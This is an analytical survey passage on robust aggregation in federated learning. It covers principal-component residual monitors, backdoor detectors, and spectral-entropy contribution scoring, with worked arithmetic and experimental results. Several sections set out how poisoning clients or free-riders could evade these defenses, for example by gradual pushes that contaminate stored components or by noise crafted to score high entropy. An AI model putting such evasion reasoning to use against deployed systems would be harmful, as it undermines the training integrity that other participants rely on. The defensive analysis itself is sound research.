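The HiDRA attack exploits both weaknesses. In a test with 100 clients and handwritten digits, 20 attackers using HiDRA reduced accuracy to about 10% under two earlier filters. RandEigen kept accuracy at 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without an attack, and took about 2 seconds per round, while the earlier filters took more than 36 seconds.

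RandEigen's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its experimental results. It bounds the expected distance between RandEigen's average and the honest average at √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the honest updates' largest standard deviation. Unlike the bounds for simpler methods, such as taking the median of each parameter, this one does not grow with the number of parameters, which is an important improvement. But the bound is 188 standard deviations when 5% of clients are malicious (ε = 0.05) and 903 when 1% are. Since fewer attackers should do less damage, the bound must be far from tight, and the experiments are better evidence that RandEigen works.

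### Watching for large residuals

DnC and RandEigen look for attackers along the first component. Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, look outside the main components instead. They expected honest updates to stay close to a small set of directions, and found that far fewer components than updates held most of the variance in a digit-reading test. Their method, FedRR, has a learning phase and a monitoring phase:

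1. The server collects all updates from a number of early rounds, which it assumes are free of attacks. The experiments used 50 rounds with five clients, or 250 updates.
2. It calculates the principal components and keeps enough of them to explain, for example, 95% or 99% of the variance. They form the columns of a matrix B.
3. In each later round, it computes every client's residual, ‖xᵢ − B(Bᵀxᵢ)‖.
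4. It ranks the clients by residual and converts each rank to a number Z, which follows a standard normal distribution if all rankings are equally likely.
5. It updates a running total for each client, S ← max(0, S + Z − k/2), where k controls how quickly the total fades. It raises an alarm when a client's total exceeds a threshold H.

As the brackets in step 3 show, the method computes Bᵀxᵢ first, which gives a vector with one entry per component. Computing BBᵀ first would take far more work because it would create a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, or 18 trillion entries for the network in the experiments.

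Ranking makes the false-alarm rate predictable even though nobody has a good statistical model of how residuals are distributed during training. If clients' data are IID and nobody cheats, every ranking is equally likely, so the server can simulate random rankings before training and choose H to give any desired false-alarm rate. Xie and colleagues accepted an average of one false alarm per 30 rounds, which is frequent for a system that trains for hundreds of rounds.

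With five clients, a client that has the largest residual in every round gets an average Z of 1.4. If k = 0.4, its total rises by about 1.2 per round and passes the threshold of 3.84 in the fourth round. The measured delays were close to this. In the experiments, one of the five clients turned malicious after the learning phase, and Xie and colleagues compared residuals with a version that monitored the norms of the updates:

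| What the malicious client did | Average rounds to alarm, residual | Average rounds to alarm, norm |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 1 in 250 labels | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Added noise to its images | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Added noise to its model | 4.4 | 21.1 |

The difference is largest for noise added directly to the model because this noise falls almost entirely outside the main components. Suppose an honest update has norm 1 and residual 0.1, and an attacker adds noise of size 0.3 at right angles to it. The norm rises only to 1.04, while the residual more than triples, to 0.32.

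For the same reason, FedRR should detect free-riders that send pure noise well. It would miss a zero update, which has a residual of 0 and so ranks as the least suspicious in every round. The server could add a second running total that rises when a client's residual is unusually small, and the ranking argument would apply equally to it. Xie and colleagues did not include one because they were looking for attackers.

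Non-IID data undermine the ranking argument. A client like c may have the largest residual in every round because its data differ, and the server would accuse it after about four rounds. Including c in the learning phase helps only if the server keeps the component that c uses. Xie and colleagues call the assumption that clients are similar a major limitation of their method.

### Looking for updates that are too uniform

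Principal components can also serve as a map on which to compare clients. In *STAR-FL* (2026), Tabassum and Wu use such a map to find backdoor attackers, whose shared goal should make their updates more uniform than honest ones. FoolsGold relies on the same idea but compares the updates directly. STAR-FL checks each round like this:

1. The server takes only the updates to the network's last layer, where a backdoor links the secret pattern to the attacker's chosen answer.
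2. It reduces them to two principal components and divides the clients into two clusters.
3. It calculates the average cosine similarity within each cluster and suspects the cluster with the higher value. It also removes clients that lie far from the centre of their own cluster.
4. It compares each client's update with a running average of that client's earlier updates. This is meant to catch attackers that poison only some rounds.
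5. For each parameter, it adds up the signs of the remaining updates. If the clients do not clearly agree on a direction, it moves the parameter the opposite way.

The text and the pseudocode combine the checks in steps 3 and 4 differently. In the text, the server removes a client if both checks flag it, but in the pseudocode, it removes a client if either check does.

Tabassum and Wu tested STAR-FL with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor worked 3.6% of the time under STAR-FL, compared with 100% under plain averaging and 39.5% under FoolsGold. On CIFAR-10, it worked 4.1% of the time under STAR-FL, 77.5% under plain averaging and 71.3% under FoolsGold. However, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower under STAR-FL (72.6%) than under plain averaging (78.1%).

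The projection step may not account for most of the defense's effect. In a test with 10% malicious clients, the sign rule alone limited the backdoor's success rate to 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10. The clustering step alone was about as effective, at 2.0% and 4.6%, and preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-10 (78.2% against 75.3%).

Because the server always splits clients into two clusters, it also flags some as suspicious in every round, even when all are honest. In the four-client example, the clusters would be a with b and c with z. After the server subtracts the mean, c and z point in the same direction on the two-dimensional map because both lack what a and b share. So the server would flag c and z, although they have nothing else in common. For non-IID data, Tabassum and Wu used a statistical test to choose the number of clusters and did not remove distant clients. The backdoor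 still worked 20.1% of the time on Fashion-MNIST when 30% of clients were malicious and the data were strongly non-IID.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, apply principal component analysis to the similarities between clients instead of the updates themselves. The server first makes a table of the cosine similarities between all clients' last-layer updates. This table resembles the matrix G, except that every update counts as if it had length 1. Each client's row shows how similar it is to everyone else, and the server proceeds from there:

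1. It reduces each row to two principal components, which gives every client a point on a map.
2. It finds the centre of the map by taking the median of each coordinate.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each client's point and the centre, and adds the result to that client's total from earlier rounds.
4. It subtracts the first quartile of the totals from every total, sets negative results to 0, and uses what remains as weights for the average.

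In a test of FL-Defender on CIFAR-10, four of 20 clients labelled dogs as cats. With IID data, the final model mistook 15.0% of dogs for cats under FL-Defender, 16.4% under FoolsGold and 33.6% under plain averaging. The model made this mistake 13.1% of the time without an attack, so FL-Defender removed most of the damage. Its advantage over FoolsGold was larger with non-IID data, where the model mistook 16.6% of dogs for cats under FL-Defender and 25.5% under FoolsGold. No method, including FL-Defender, worked well against backdoors on non-IID CIFAR-10.

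Subtracting the first quartile gives roughly a quarter of the clients a weight of 0. This suits Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's assumption that up to 20% of clients are attackers, but about five of 20 clients lose their influence even if all are honest. The excluded clients may well be those with the most unusual data, because the method gives more weight to clients near the centre.

### Discarding the smallest scores

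These methods are all designed to detect attackers. An information filter would instead calculate the scores without subtracting the mean and discard clients with low scores, on the grounds that their updates add little along the main directions of training. No published method appears to do this.

The closest method is *GPFL* (2024), which selects clients by projecting their gradients onto a single direction, the global momentum. This is a running combination of earlier gradients that indicates where training is heading. *GPFL* hypothesizes that a client contributes more if its gradient lies closer to this direction. It uses projection instead of cosine similarity because projection also accounts for the gradient's length.

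If the momentum points along the first axis in the four-client example, a and b score 3 while c and z score 0, the same as with one principal component. Unlike a principal component, the momentum has a definite forward direction, so the reverse of a would score −3. The server can therefore tell an update that helps training from one that opposes it. According to *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), two other methods, FOLB and FedPNS, use the sign similarly, removing clients with negative inner products.

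Other methods score updates by size alone. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* describes a rule that ignores an update if the client's model hardly differs from the shared one. In *Client Selection in Federated Learning based on Gradients Importance* (2021), each client first sends the norm of its gradient, and the server then requests the full gradient only from the clients with the largest norms. This saves communication because a norm is a single number, but a dishonest client could report a false one. The method favors large gradients because they probably come from clients with unusual data, which the model has yet to learn. In the example, a and b have norms of 3.16, c has 2 and z has 0, so the norm separates c from z without any choice of r.

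An information filter based on projection is harder to justify because the server can use the norm instead in some cases. An update with a low score and a low residual must have a small norm, so the server can find it without principal components. The projection score adds information only when an update has a low score and a high residual, which means that the update is large but points in an unusual direction. Such an update may come from rare data, or it may be noise. A random vector of length 2 is almost orthogonal to the other clients' updates, so it scores close to 0 on the components those updates determine and has a residual of almost 2, just like c with one component.

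Keeping more components does not solve this problem. If the server raises r until the components include the direction c uses, they will also include the direction of a noise vector of the same length, because the two have the same energy. Both scores then rise to about 2.

A low-score filter would also miss the more convincing free-riders. A copied update scores the same as the original, and a delta-weight update usually scores well too. If the last aggregate was (1.5, 0, 0.5), a free-rider that resubmits it scores 1.5 with one component, while the honest client with rare data scores 0.

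## What the projection method assumes

A projection score compares an update with a few directions taken from other updates. The comparison is useful only if honest updates share a few directions, those directions matter for training, and the server learned them from honest clients and measures all updates on the same scale. Most of these conditions can fail even when every client is honest.

### Few directions over many rounds

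The idea that training uses few directions comes from research on ordinary training, where all the data is in one place. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly in a small subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions). The loss curves most sharply in these directions, which change slowly during training.

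Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022), in *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, tested the idea with principal component analysis. They trained four kinds of network, saved the gradients from every pass through the data, and counted the components needed to hold 95% or 99% of the variance. They often needed only about a tenth as many components as gradients. But they trained each network in one place, so the experiment shows that gradients within a training run repeat many of the same directions. It doesn't test whether different clients share those directions.

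Their method for federated learning, the Look-back Gradient Multiplier (LBGM), accordingly compares each client only with itself:

1. In the first round, each client sends its full update s, and both the client and the server keep a copy.
2. In later rounds, the client trains as usual and measures the angle α between its new update u and s.
3. If sin²α is below a threshold, the client sends only the number ρ = (u · s) / ‖s‖², and the server uses ρs in place of u.
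4. Otherwise, the client sends u in full, and u replaces s.

If s = (3, 4) and u = (6, 7), then ρ = 46/25 = 1.84 and the server uses (5.52, 7.36), which is close to u. LBGM saves communication but would help free-riders. A client could train once and then send only made-up multipliers, and the server would have no new vector to examine.

Before building their residual monitor, Xie and colleagues checked whether updates from several clients shared directions. They pooled 2,500 updates from five clients over 500 rounds and found that far fewer than 2,500 components accounted for 95% to 99.9% of the variance. However, pooling doesn't separate similarity between clients from repetition within each client, since either one lowers the number of components needed. The clients also had IID data and identical training settings.

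Edin, Kieffer and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning*, measured the two kinds of similarity separately with 20 clients. In a small digit-reading network with IID data, clients' updates were similar at first but much less so later. With non-IID data, the similarity started lower and stayed steadier. In ResNet18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, clients' updates were more similar with non-IID data than with IID data, the opposite of what one might expect. A ResNet18 client's successive updates also became less similar when the client took more local steps. A server therefore has to measure how similar its own clients' updates are.

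Edin and colleagues also note that when clients compress their updates by projecting them onto the server's components, those components must come from an earlier round. In one test, the server recomputed the components every three rounds. ResNet18 then took 185 rounds instead of 87 to reach 65% accuracy with IID data, and 202 instead of 81 to reach 55% with non-IID data. Part of this delay comes from information the components left out even when they were new, and part from the components being out of date.

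Memory also limits the method. At four bytes per entry, the 250 updates in Xie and colleagues' learning phase take up 4.3 gigabytes. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, even 50 stored updates at two bytes per entry would take up 7 terabytes.

### Why a small rank in one round proves little

Any n updates span at most n dimensions. Even ten random updates to a model with a million parameters fit perfectly into ten components, so a perfect fit is not evidence of structure. The relevant measure is how quickly the cumulative energy rises as components are added.

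Suppose 100 updates have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity c. The first component then holds (1 + 99c)/100 of the energy, and each of the other 99 holds (1 − c)/100.

| Cosine similarity of each pair | Energy in the first component | Components needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 95 |
| 0.2 | 20.8% | 94 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 90 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 50 |

Even when clients' updates are very similar, capturing them takes many components, because the part of each update that isn't shared points in a different direction. Real clients may form groups, which would reduce the number of components needed. One of Edin and colleagues' compression methods uses shared components only if four of a possible 20 hold 80% of the energy. If all pairs of clients were equally similar, their updates would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to meet that threshold. For ResNet18, the method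 often fell back on predicting each client's update from that client's past updates.

Measurements of similarity within a round vary widely. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports that updates from 50 clients learning to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts were nearly perpendicular on average. The length of the aggregate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients, as Pythagoras' theorem predicts for perpendicular vectors, so quadrupling the number of clients halved the length.

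By contrast, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that updates from federated averaging pointed in almost the same direction with IID data, and were less alike with non-IID data. When each client instead sent the gradient from a single step, the similarity between updates varied widely even with IID data and was negative for many pairs.

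Updates can be nearly orthogonal within a round and still have low rank over many rounds. Suppose each of 50 clients repeats its own update for 100 rounds, and each client's update is orthogonal to all the others'. Fifty components then describe all 5,000 updates exactly. If the server kept only ten of those components, it could give 40 honest clients a score of 0.

### High variance without much information

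Principal components are the directions in which updates vary most, and these may be the directions in which clients disagree. Suppose two clients send (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Without subtracting the mean, the first component is the first axis, with 80% of the energy. But their updates cancel along that axis, and the aggregate is (0, 1). The first component captures only the disagreement and none of the change to the shared model. Clients whose data have different labels can produce this pattern.

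*FedLore* (Liu, 2026) describes a related problem in compressed training. If each client keeps only the strongest directions of its own gradient, the average of the compressed gradients may lose a direction needed to train the shared model. FedLore instead gives all clients the same directions and renews them every round. In a test with 20 clients and a language model with 350 million parameters, the validation loss was 3.55 with shared directions and 3.89 when clients chose their own. The loss was 5.95 when the shared directions stayed fixed throughout training. Sharing alone does not guarantee progress, and Liu's proof requires the directions to cover enough of the overall gradient.

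A direction that contains most of the gradient's energy may still be a poor one to follow. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, restricted training to the sharply curved directions that contain most of the gradient, and the loss stopped falling. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, explain this for quadratic losses.

The loss ½(100x² + y²) equals 1 at x = 0.1 and y = 1. The gradient there is (10, 1), with 99% of its energy in the x direction. With a step size of 0.021, moving only along x overshoots the minimum and raises the loss to 1.105, while moving only along y lowers it to 0.979. Deng and colleagues proved that a range of step sizes with this effect exists whenever the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in the rest.

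This is a reason for caution about projection scores, but it isn't direct evidence against them, because the sharply curved directions need not match the principal components of clients' updates. A client update also sums many local steps, so some of the back-and-forth movement across the minimum cancels out.

Noise can create a principal component if honest clients' updates have little in common. With 50 honest updates of length 1 at right angles to each other, every component has an energy of 1. A random vector of length 1.1 has an energy of 1.21 and becomes the first component. If the honest updates had a cosine similarity of 0.2, their first component would have an energy of 10.8, and the random vector would need a length of about 3.3 to replace it.

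A badly scaled update can do the same, because energy grows with the square of length. Honest clients sometimes send such updates when the shared model fits their data so badly that the gradient explodes. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* describes this in a test on handwritten characters, where training accuracy sometimes fell by at least half in a single round. This happened in 80% of the runs with 800 clients per round and in none of those with 10. Each failure came with a spike in the length of the aggregate. Clipping, which shortens any update above a length limit, prevented all of these failures.

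Rare data has the opposite problem, since it can be informative without adding much variance. LBGM's results give a rough idea of how much information a small residual can contain. When the stored update is the only component, LBGM's sin²α is the residual's share of an update's energy. In Azam and colleagues' test with 100 clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, dropping residuals with up to 20% of the energy reduced accuracy by 14%. With a limit of 5%, accuracy fell by 4%, and with a limit of 1%, it barely changed.

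### Where the components come from

A server can compute components from the current round, early rounds it believes were clean, past aggregates, or its own trusted data. Attackers can influence these sources in different ways.

| Source | Effect of gradual contamination | Main weakness otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Current round | None carries over to the next round | A group of colluding clients can take over at once |
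| Early rounds | Permanent if it happens during the learning phase, none afterwards | The components become outdated |
| Past aggregates | Builds up slowly and lasts until the old aggregates drop out | The components adapt slowly |
| Trusted data | None, unless someone tampers with the data | The data may lack rare cases |

In the current round, colluders can determine the first component, as the copies of c did in the four-client example. If 20 honest updates of length 1 have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.2, five identical updates of length 1 at right angles to them are enough to do this.

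Xie and colleagues compute the components from early rounds. Outdated components increase every client's residual, which makes attackers harder to detect. This does not cause more false alarms when the data are IID, because the method ranks clients against each other.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) computes the components from the last 50 aggregates. The server applies the distance-based filter Krum to the clients' projections, then removes updates with large residuals. The aggregates should be cleaner than individual updates because they have already passed through the filter. But attackers can each add a small push in a new direction to an otherwise honest update and increase it slowly enough to keep the residual below the limit. If attackers have 20% of the weight, a push of 0.1 from each moves the aggregate by 0.02. As these aggregates accumulate, the components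 begin to cover the new direction, and the attackers can push harder without a larger residual.

Aggregates are also a doubtful standard for judging individual clients. SpectralKrum sets its limit at the 98th percentile of the aggregates' residuals. Suppose ten clients send updates of length 1 at right angles to each other. Their aggregate is only 0.32 long, so its residual can't be larger than that. Each honest update has a part of length 0.95 outside the aggregate's direction, and unless earlier aggregates cover that part, the server would reject all ten. SpectralKrum then keeps the update with the smallest residual among those Krum chose. If one of these were a zero update, SpectralKrum would keep it and the model would not change.

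Components computed from past aggregates are particularly bad at exposing delta-weight updates. A free-rider that resubmits the last aggregate sends a vector that the server used to compute the components, so that vector can have a high score and almost no residual.

Trusted data avoids these problems. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes an existing method, FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives clients more weight if their updates point the same way as its own. The server could train on different parts of the dataset to get several components instead of one direction. But a hospital whose patients have a disease missing from that dataset might still get a low score. Tripathi and colleagues add that a server that works with phones often has no labelled data.

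### Layers, learning rates and local steps

Principal component analysis gives equal weight to a change of 0.01 anywhere in the model, so large layers dominate. Two layers near the end of ResNet18 contain about a third of its parameters. The final layer, which produces the prediction, has only 5,130 of the 11.2 million, or 0.05%. If all parameters changed by similar amounts, even reversing the final layer's update would barely affect the score.

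Some detectors therefore examine only the last layer. This takes little compute and makes differences in labels easy to see, but it also makes honest clients with unusual labels stand out. These detectors may miss differences in the data that mainly affect earlier layers, and a client could escape detection by training only the last layer. Computing components separately for each layer would prevent large layers from dominating, but the server would then have to combine many scores. Tripathi and colleagues leave this per-layer approach to future work.

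The number of local steps affects an update's length. If clients make one pass over their data in batches of 20, a client with 100 examples takes 5 steps and one with 1,000 takes 50. If the steps all point roughly the same way, the second client's update is about ten times as long and has 100 times the energy. Its higher score then mostly reflects how much data the client has.

The server can remove this effect by scaling every non-zero update to length 1, but then length no longer distinguishes a client that took one step from one that took 50. Near convergence, scaling also enlarges tiny updates that consist mostly of random batch noise. The residual also stops adding information to the score, because the squared lengths of the projection and the residual always add up to 1. Dividing each update by its number of steps keeps more information, but clients could lie about that number. Clipping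 is safer for finding empty updates because it limits long updates without enlarging short ones.

A falling learning rate causes a similar problem when the server pools updates from many rounds. If the rate drops to a tenth halfway through training, updates from the second half may be a tenth as long and contribute only about 1% of the total energy. Components chosen to hold 99% of the energy could then miss the second half completely. Azam and colleagues noticed that a changing learning rate affected their principal components but did not investigate further.

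### Choosing the number of components

Most methods either fix the number of components, r, in advance or keep enough components to retain a chosen share of the energy. Xie and colleagues suggest 95% or 99%, while Edin and colleagues used 80% for compression. Tripathi and colleagues propose stopping where the energies drop sharply, but they did not test this.

SpectralKrum's default settings show how fixing the number of components can go wrong. The server stores 50 aggregates and discards the longest 10% and the shortest 10% before it computes 50 components. But the remaining 40 aggregates can have at most 40 components. According to the paper's text, the server should then skip the projection and take the median of each parameter, although the pseudocode omits this check. If the server instead used all the available components, they would fit the 40 aggregates exactly, including any noise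 or malicious influence in them.

Keeping too few components causes false alarms for clients with rare data. Suppose every update has length 1, and one client's updates always include a part of length 0.3 in a direction that no other client uses. That direction has 0.3² = 0.09 of the client's energy, and its share of all clients' energy shrinks as more clients join.

| Number of clients | Energy in the rare direction | Rule that keeps 99% | Rule that keeps 99.9% |
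|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8% | must include it | must include it |
| 20 | 0.45% | may omit it | must include it |
| 100 | 0.09% | may omit it | may omit it |

If the components omit this direction, the client's residual is at least 0.3 in every round, which could set off Xie and colleagues' monitor. With five clients, a 95% rule could omit the direction, but a 99% rule would not. With 20 clients, even the 99% rule could omit it.

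Raising r reduces these false alarms but makes attackers harder to find, because the extra components may also cover their directions. Liu's experiments suggest that the benefit to training levels off. For the 350-million-parameter language model, raising the rank from 64 to 256 clearly lowered the loss, while 384 was only slightly better. But a rank that works well for training may still leave out one client's rare data, because that client has little effect on the average loss.

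If the same clients return every round, the server can instead compare each client's residual with that client's earlier residuals. A hospital with unusual patients would then have a high but steady residual, and only a change would raise an alarm. This would not catch a client that cheated from the start, and an honest hospital could still trigger an alarm if its patients changed.

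## Spectral entropy of a single update

In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues measure how evenly a single update's energy spreads over different directions, without comparing it with other updates as projection does. They use only the network's last layer, where each class has its own weights. They expect a client with many classes to change this layer in more directions than a client with few classes. The server needs neither test data nor clients' reports of how much data they hold.

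### Calculating the entropy

1. The server writes the last-layer update as a matrix M with one row per class and one column per feature (the numbers that earlier layers pass to the last one). For ResNet18 with ten classes, M has 10 rows and 512 columns.
2. It computes A = MMᵀ, which has one row and one column per class. This is built like the matrix G used for projection, with classes in place of clients.
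3. It finds the eigenvalues of A and divides each by their sum. The results, p₁ to p_C for C classes, are the shares of the update's energy along C perpendicular directions.
4. It computes the entropy, counting 0 ln 0 as 0:

S = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

This is the von Neumann entropy from quantum physics, also called spectral entropy because a matrix's eigenvalues are its spectrum. If the energy spreads evenly over m directions, the entropy is ln m. With ten classes, an even spread gives ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and having all the energy in one direction gives 0. A 90/10 split between two directions gives 0.33.

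Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum removes the update's length, so an update and a version ten times as long have the same entropy. An update and its negative also have the same entropy, because the signs cancel in MMᵀ. The entropy of a zero update is undefined, because its eigenvalues sum to zero.

Other researchers use "entropy" to mean something different. *An Informativeness-based Clustered Federated Learning Method for Reliable Traffic Prediction* (Barbieri, Fontanesi and colleagues, 2026) scores a gradient by ½ ln(2πeσ²), where σ² is the variance of its entries. This score depends only on the size of the entries, and doubling the gradient raises it by 0.69.

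### Why entropy should track the range of classes

A single training example changes the last layer's weights by a multiple of the rank-one matrix (y − q)hᵀ, where h is the example's feature vector, q is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If all of a client's examples belong to one class, they produce nearly the same change, so the spectral entropy of the client's update stays close to 0. Each additional class can add a direction and raise the entropy.

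Ukaye and colleagues base their argument on neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found this pattern in three kinds of network on seven image datasets. They kept training the networks after errors on the training data had almost disappeared. The features of each class converged to that class's average, and the last layer's weights aligned with these averages. Measured from their common centre, the averages became equally long, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between every pair.

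For ten classes that cosine is −0.11, so the class directions are almost at right angles. Ukaye and colleagues split the update's energy among these directions and argue that the eigenvalues of A approximately equal the energy in each one. If so, the entropy measures how evenly a client's update covers the classes.

One weakness of the argument is that neural collapse describes networks trained to near-perfect accuracy on balanced data, while a federated model with non-IID clients spends most of its rounds far from that state. This may matter less than it seems, because *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that the pattern develops gradually and begins before training errors vanish.

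A more serious problem is that the changes to the different classes' weights must also be at right angles to each other, not just the class directions. For example, a two-class update with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has half its energy in each class, which suggests an entropy of ln 2, but both rows lie on one line, so the spectral entropy is 0. Honest updates in a two-class task with two outputs always have this form, because standard training raises one output by exactly as much as it lowers the other. Spectral entropy would therefore be useless for a two-output model that predicts whether a patient will survive.

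With more classes, the rows of an honest update still add up to zero if clients use the usual cross-entropy loss and plain gradient descent without weight decay. For ten classes, the rows therefore span at most nine dimensions, so the spectral entropy of an honest update is at most ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

### SpectralFed

SpectralFed uses the entropies as weights in the average:

1. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and returns the result.
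2. The server computes the entropy Sᵢ of each client's last-layer update.
3. It smooths the entropy over rounds by taking 90% of the client's previous smoothed value and 10% of the new one.
4. It divides each smoothed entropy by the sum over all clients and uses the results to average the full models.

Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of directions, so a client's weight grows more slowly than the number of directions in its update. A client with nine equally strong directions gets about three times the weight of a client with two.

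The formula given for the implementation divides A by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), whereas the definition divides A by the sum of its eigenvalues. Ukaye and colleagues call the two versions equivalent up to a scaling factor, but that factor depends on the update. If one client's energy spreads evenly over ten directions and another's over five, the second client gets 70% of the first one's weight under the definition and 49% under the implementation formula. If the code follows that formula, the experiments penalised narrow clients more than the definition implies.

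### SpectralFuse

Entropy is a poor guide to how much data a client has, since a client with a few examples of every class can score as high as one with thousands. SpectralFuse therefore adds a signal from ShapFed, which Tastan, Fares and colleagues proposed in *Redefining Contributions* (2024). For each class, the server computes the cosine similarity between the client's and the aggregate's changes to that class's weights, then averages the similarities over all classes. This average is called a class-specific Shapley value, although the server doesn't calculate any Shapley values. In a test with chest X-rays and five clients, the average ranked the clients much as true Shapley values did.

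SpectralFuse combines the signals with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements:

1. The server scales both signals so that each sums to 1 over the clients.
2. It assumes that each client's true contribution stays almost constant from round to round.
3. It computes the rank correlation between its previous estimates and each new signal, which shows whether the signal still puts the clients in the same order.
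4. It assigns each signal a noise variance of 1 minus this correlation, plus 0.001.
5. It moves its estimates towards the new signals, giving more influence to the less noisy one, and uses the rescaled estimates as weights.

If the rank correlations are 0.9 for entropy and 0.5 for alignment, the variances are 0.101 and 0.501, and entropy has about five times as much influence as alignment. With the paper's settings, each round would eventually move the estimates only about 3% of the way towards the signals.

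The filter rewards consistency, which does not guarantee accuracy. In one run on CIFAR-10, it eventually gave more weight to alignment than to entropy, although alignment was the worse guide to the clients' quality. Ukaye and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the server cannot determine the true quality.

### Correlation with standalone accuracy

Ukaye and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five clients each, on FEMNIST with 100 clients, and on FedISIC, a set of skin-lesion images from six medical centres. They measured the correlation between each client's weight and its standalone accuracy, the test accuracy it reaches by training alone. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match. They also tested CGSV, an older method that uses the cosine similarity between the whole update and the aggregate.

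| Dataset and split | CGSV | ShapFed | SpectralFed | SpectralFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, different numbers of classes, equal amounts of data | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced classes, different amounts of data | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, extremely uneven random split | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, strongly uneven random split | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
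| FEMNIST, natural split | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| FedISIC, natural split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Entropy did best where clients differed in their range of classes. It did worse where they differed in the amount of data, but alignment raised the correlation there from 0.81 to 0.95. On the two datasets with natural splits, however, ShapFed alone did slightly better than either entropy method. The CIFAR correlations are also based on only five clients per run.

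The last layer was a sensible choice. When Ukaye and colleagues computed each layer's entropy separately, the correlation generally rose with depth and was usually highest in the last layer. The last layer is also quick to analyse. On FedISIC, SpectralFed took 53 milliseconds per round on the server, compared with 398 for ShapFed.

Standalone accuracy is a debatable measure of a client's value, because it reflects how well the client does alone rather than what it adds to the others. On the extremely uneven CIFAR-10 split, SpectralFed's weights correlated at 0.97 with standalone accuracy, yet the shared model reached 65.2%, compared with 67.1% with equal weights. That difference is within the variation between runs, but the result shows that a near-perfect correlation need not produce a better model. The clearest gain was on FedISIC, where accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 51.3%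 to 55.6%.

### The free-rider test

In the free-rider test, one of five clients duplicated a very small dataset until it matched the average size of the others' datasets. Ukaye and colleagues ran the test five times on CIFAR-10, with a different client as the free-rider each time. The server measured how far each client's transformed weight lay from the median and flagged outliers.

Both methods detected the free-rider with high accuracy in the middle and late phases of training. In the early phase, they missed it more often and sometimes flagged an honest client, probably because the weights had not yet separated.

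Duplicating examples does not raise the entropy because the copies add no new directions. In a single gradient step, four distinct examples give at most four directions however often the client copies them, so the entropy is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An honest client with the same four examples would get the same score. The test therefore detects only that the data lacks variety, and the server would need other evidence to conclude that the client cheated.

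### Noise, copies and specialists

Ukaye and colleagues leave zero updates to a simple norm check and malicious clients to other defences. They did not test noise, copies or delta-weight updates. Judging by the arithmetic, entropy would probably handle all three badly.

| Update | Spectral entropy | What alignment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Near the maximum | Lowers the score, but not enough |
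| Exact copy | Same as the original | Nothing |
| Delta-weight update | Probably high | Probably nothing |
| Reversed honest update | Same as the original | Lowers the score |
| Honest update from a client with one rare class | Near 0 | Little |

A random matrix with many more columns than rows has nearly equal eigenvalues, because long random rows are almost at right angles to each other and have almost the same length. In *Average Entropy of a Subsystem* (1993), Page calculated that the average entropy for m rows and n columns is about ln m − m/(2n). Page was studying random quantum states, but *Exact analytical relation between the entropies and the dominant eigenvalue* (2022) derives the same formula for a random matrix Z, using ZZ† divided by the sum of its eigenvalues. (For real numbers, Z† is Zᵀ.) For 10 rows and 512 columns, the formula gives 2.29, which is higher than any honest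 update can score under plain training.

The server could catch such noise by checking whether the rows add up to zero, but a free-rider can pass this check by subtracting the average row from each row. The entropy of the noise would still be about 2.19.

Suppose four honest clients have an entropy of 1.5 and a fifth sends noise. SpectralFed gives the noise 28% of the weight and each honest client 18%. Suppose also that all five updates have the same length and that the honest ones have a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each other in every class. Each honest client then has an alignment of 0.59 with the unweighted average, while the noise has an alignment of 0.37 because it makes up a fifth of that average. If SpectralFuse weights entropy and alignment equally, every client gets about 20% of the weight. With 100 clients, the noise has almost no alignment, but its entropy is high enough that it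 still gets about 78% of an honest client's weight.

A noisy copy can have higher entropy than its original. If an update has only one direction and a copier adds noise of the same length, the entropy rises from 0 to about 1.68. A delta-weight update, which resubmits the last aggregate, can also score higher than an honest update because it combines every client's classes. If five clients hold two classes each, with no overlap, an honest update has an entropy of roughly ln 2 (0.69), while the last aggregate could approach 2.20. The delta-weight update also tends to point the same way as the next aggregate, so an alignment check would not expose it.

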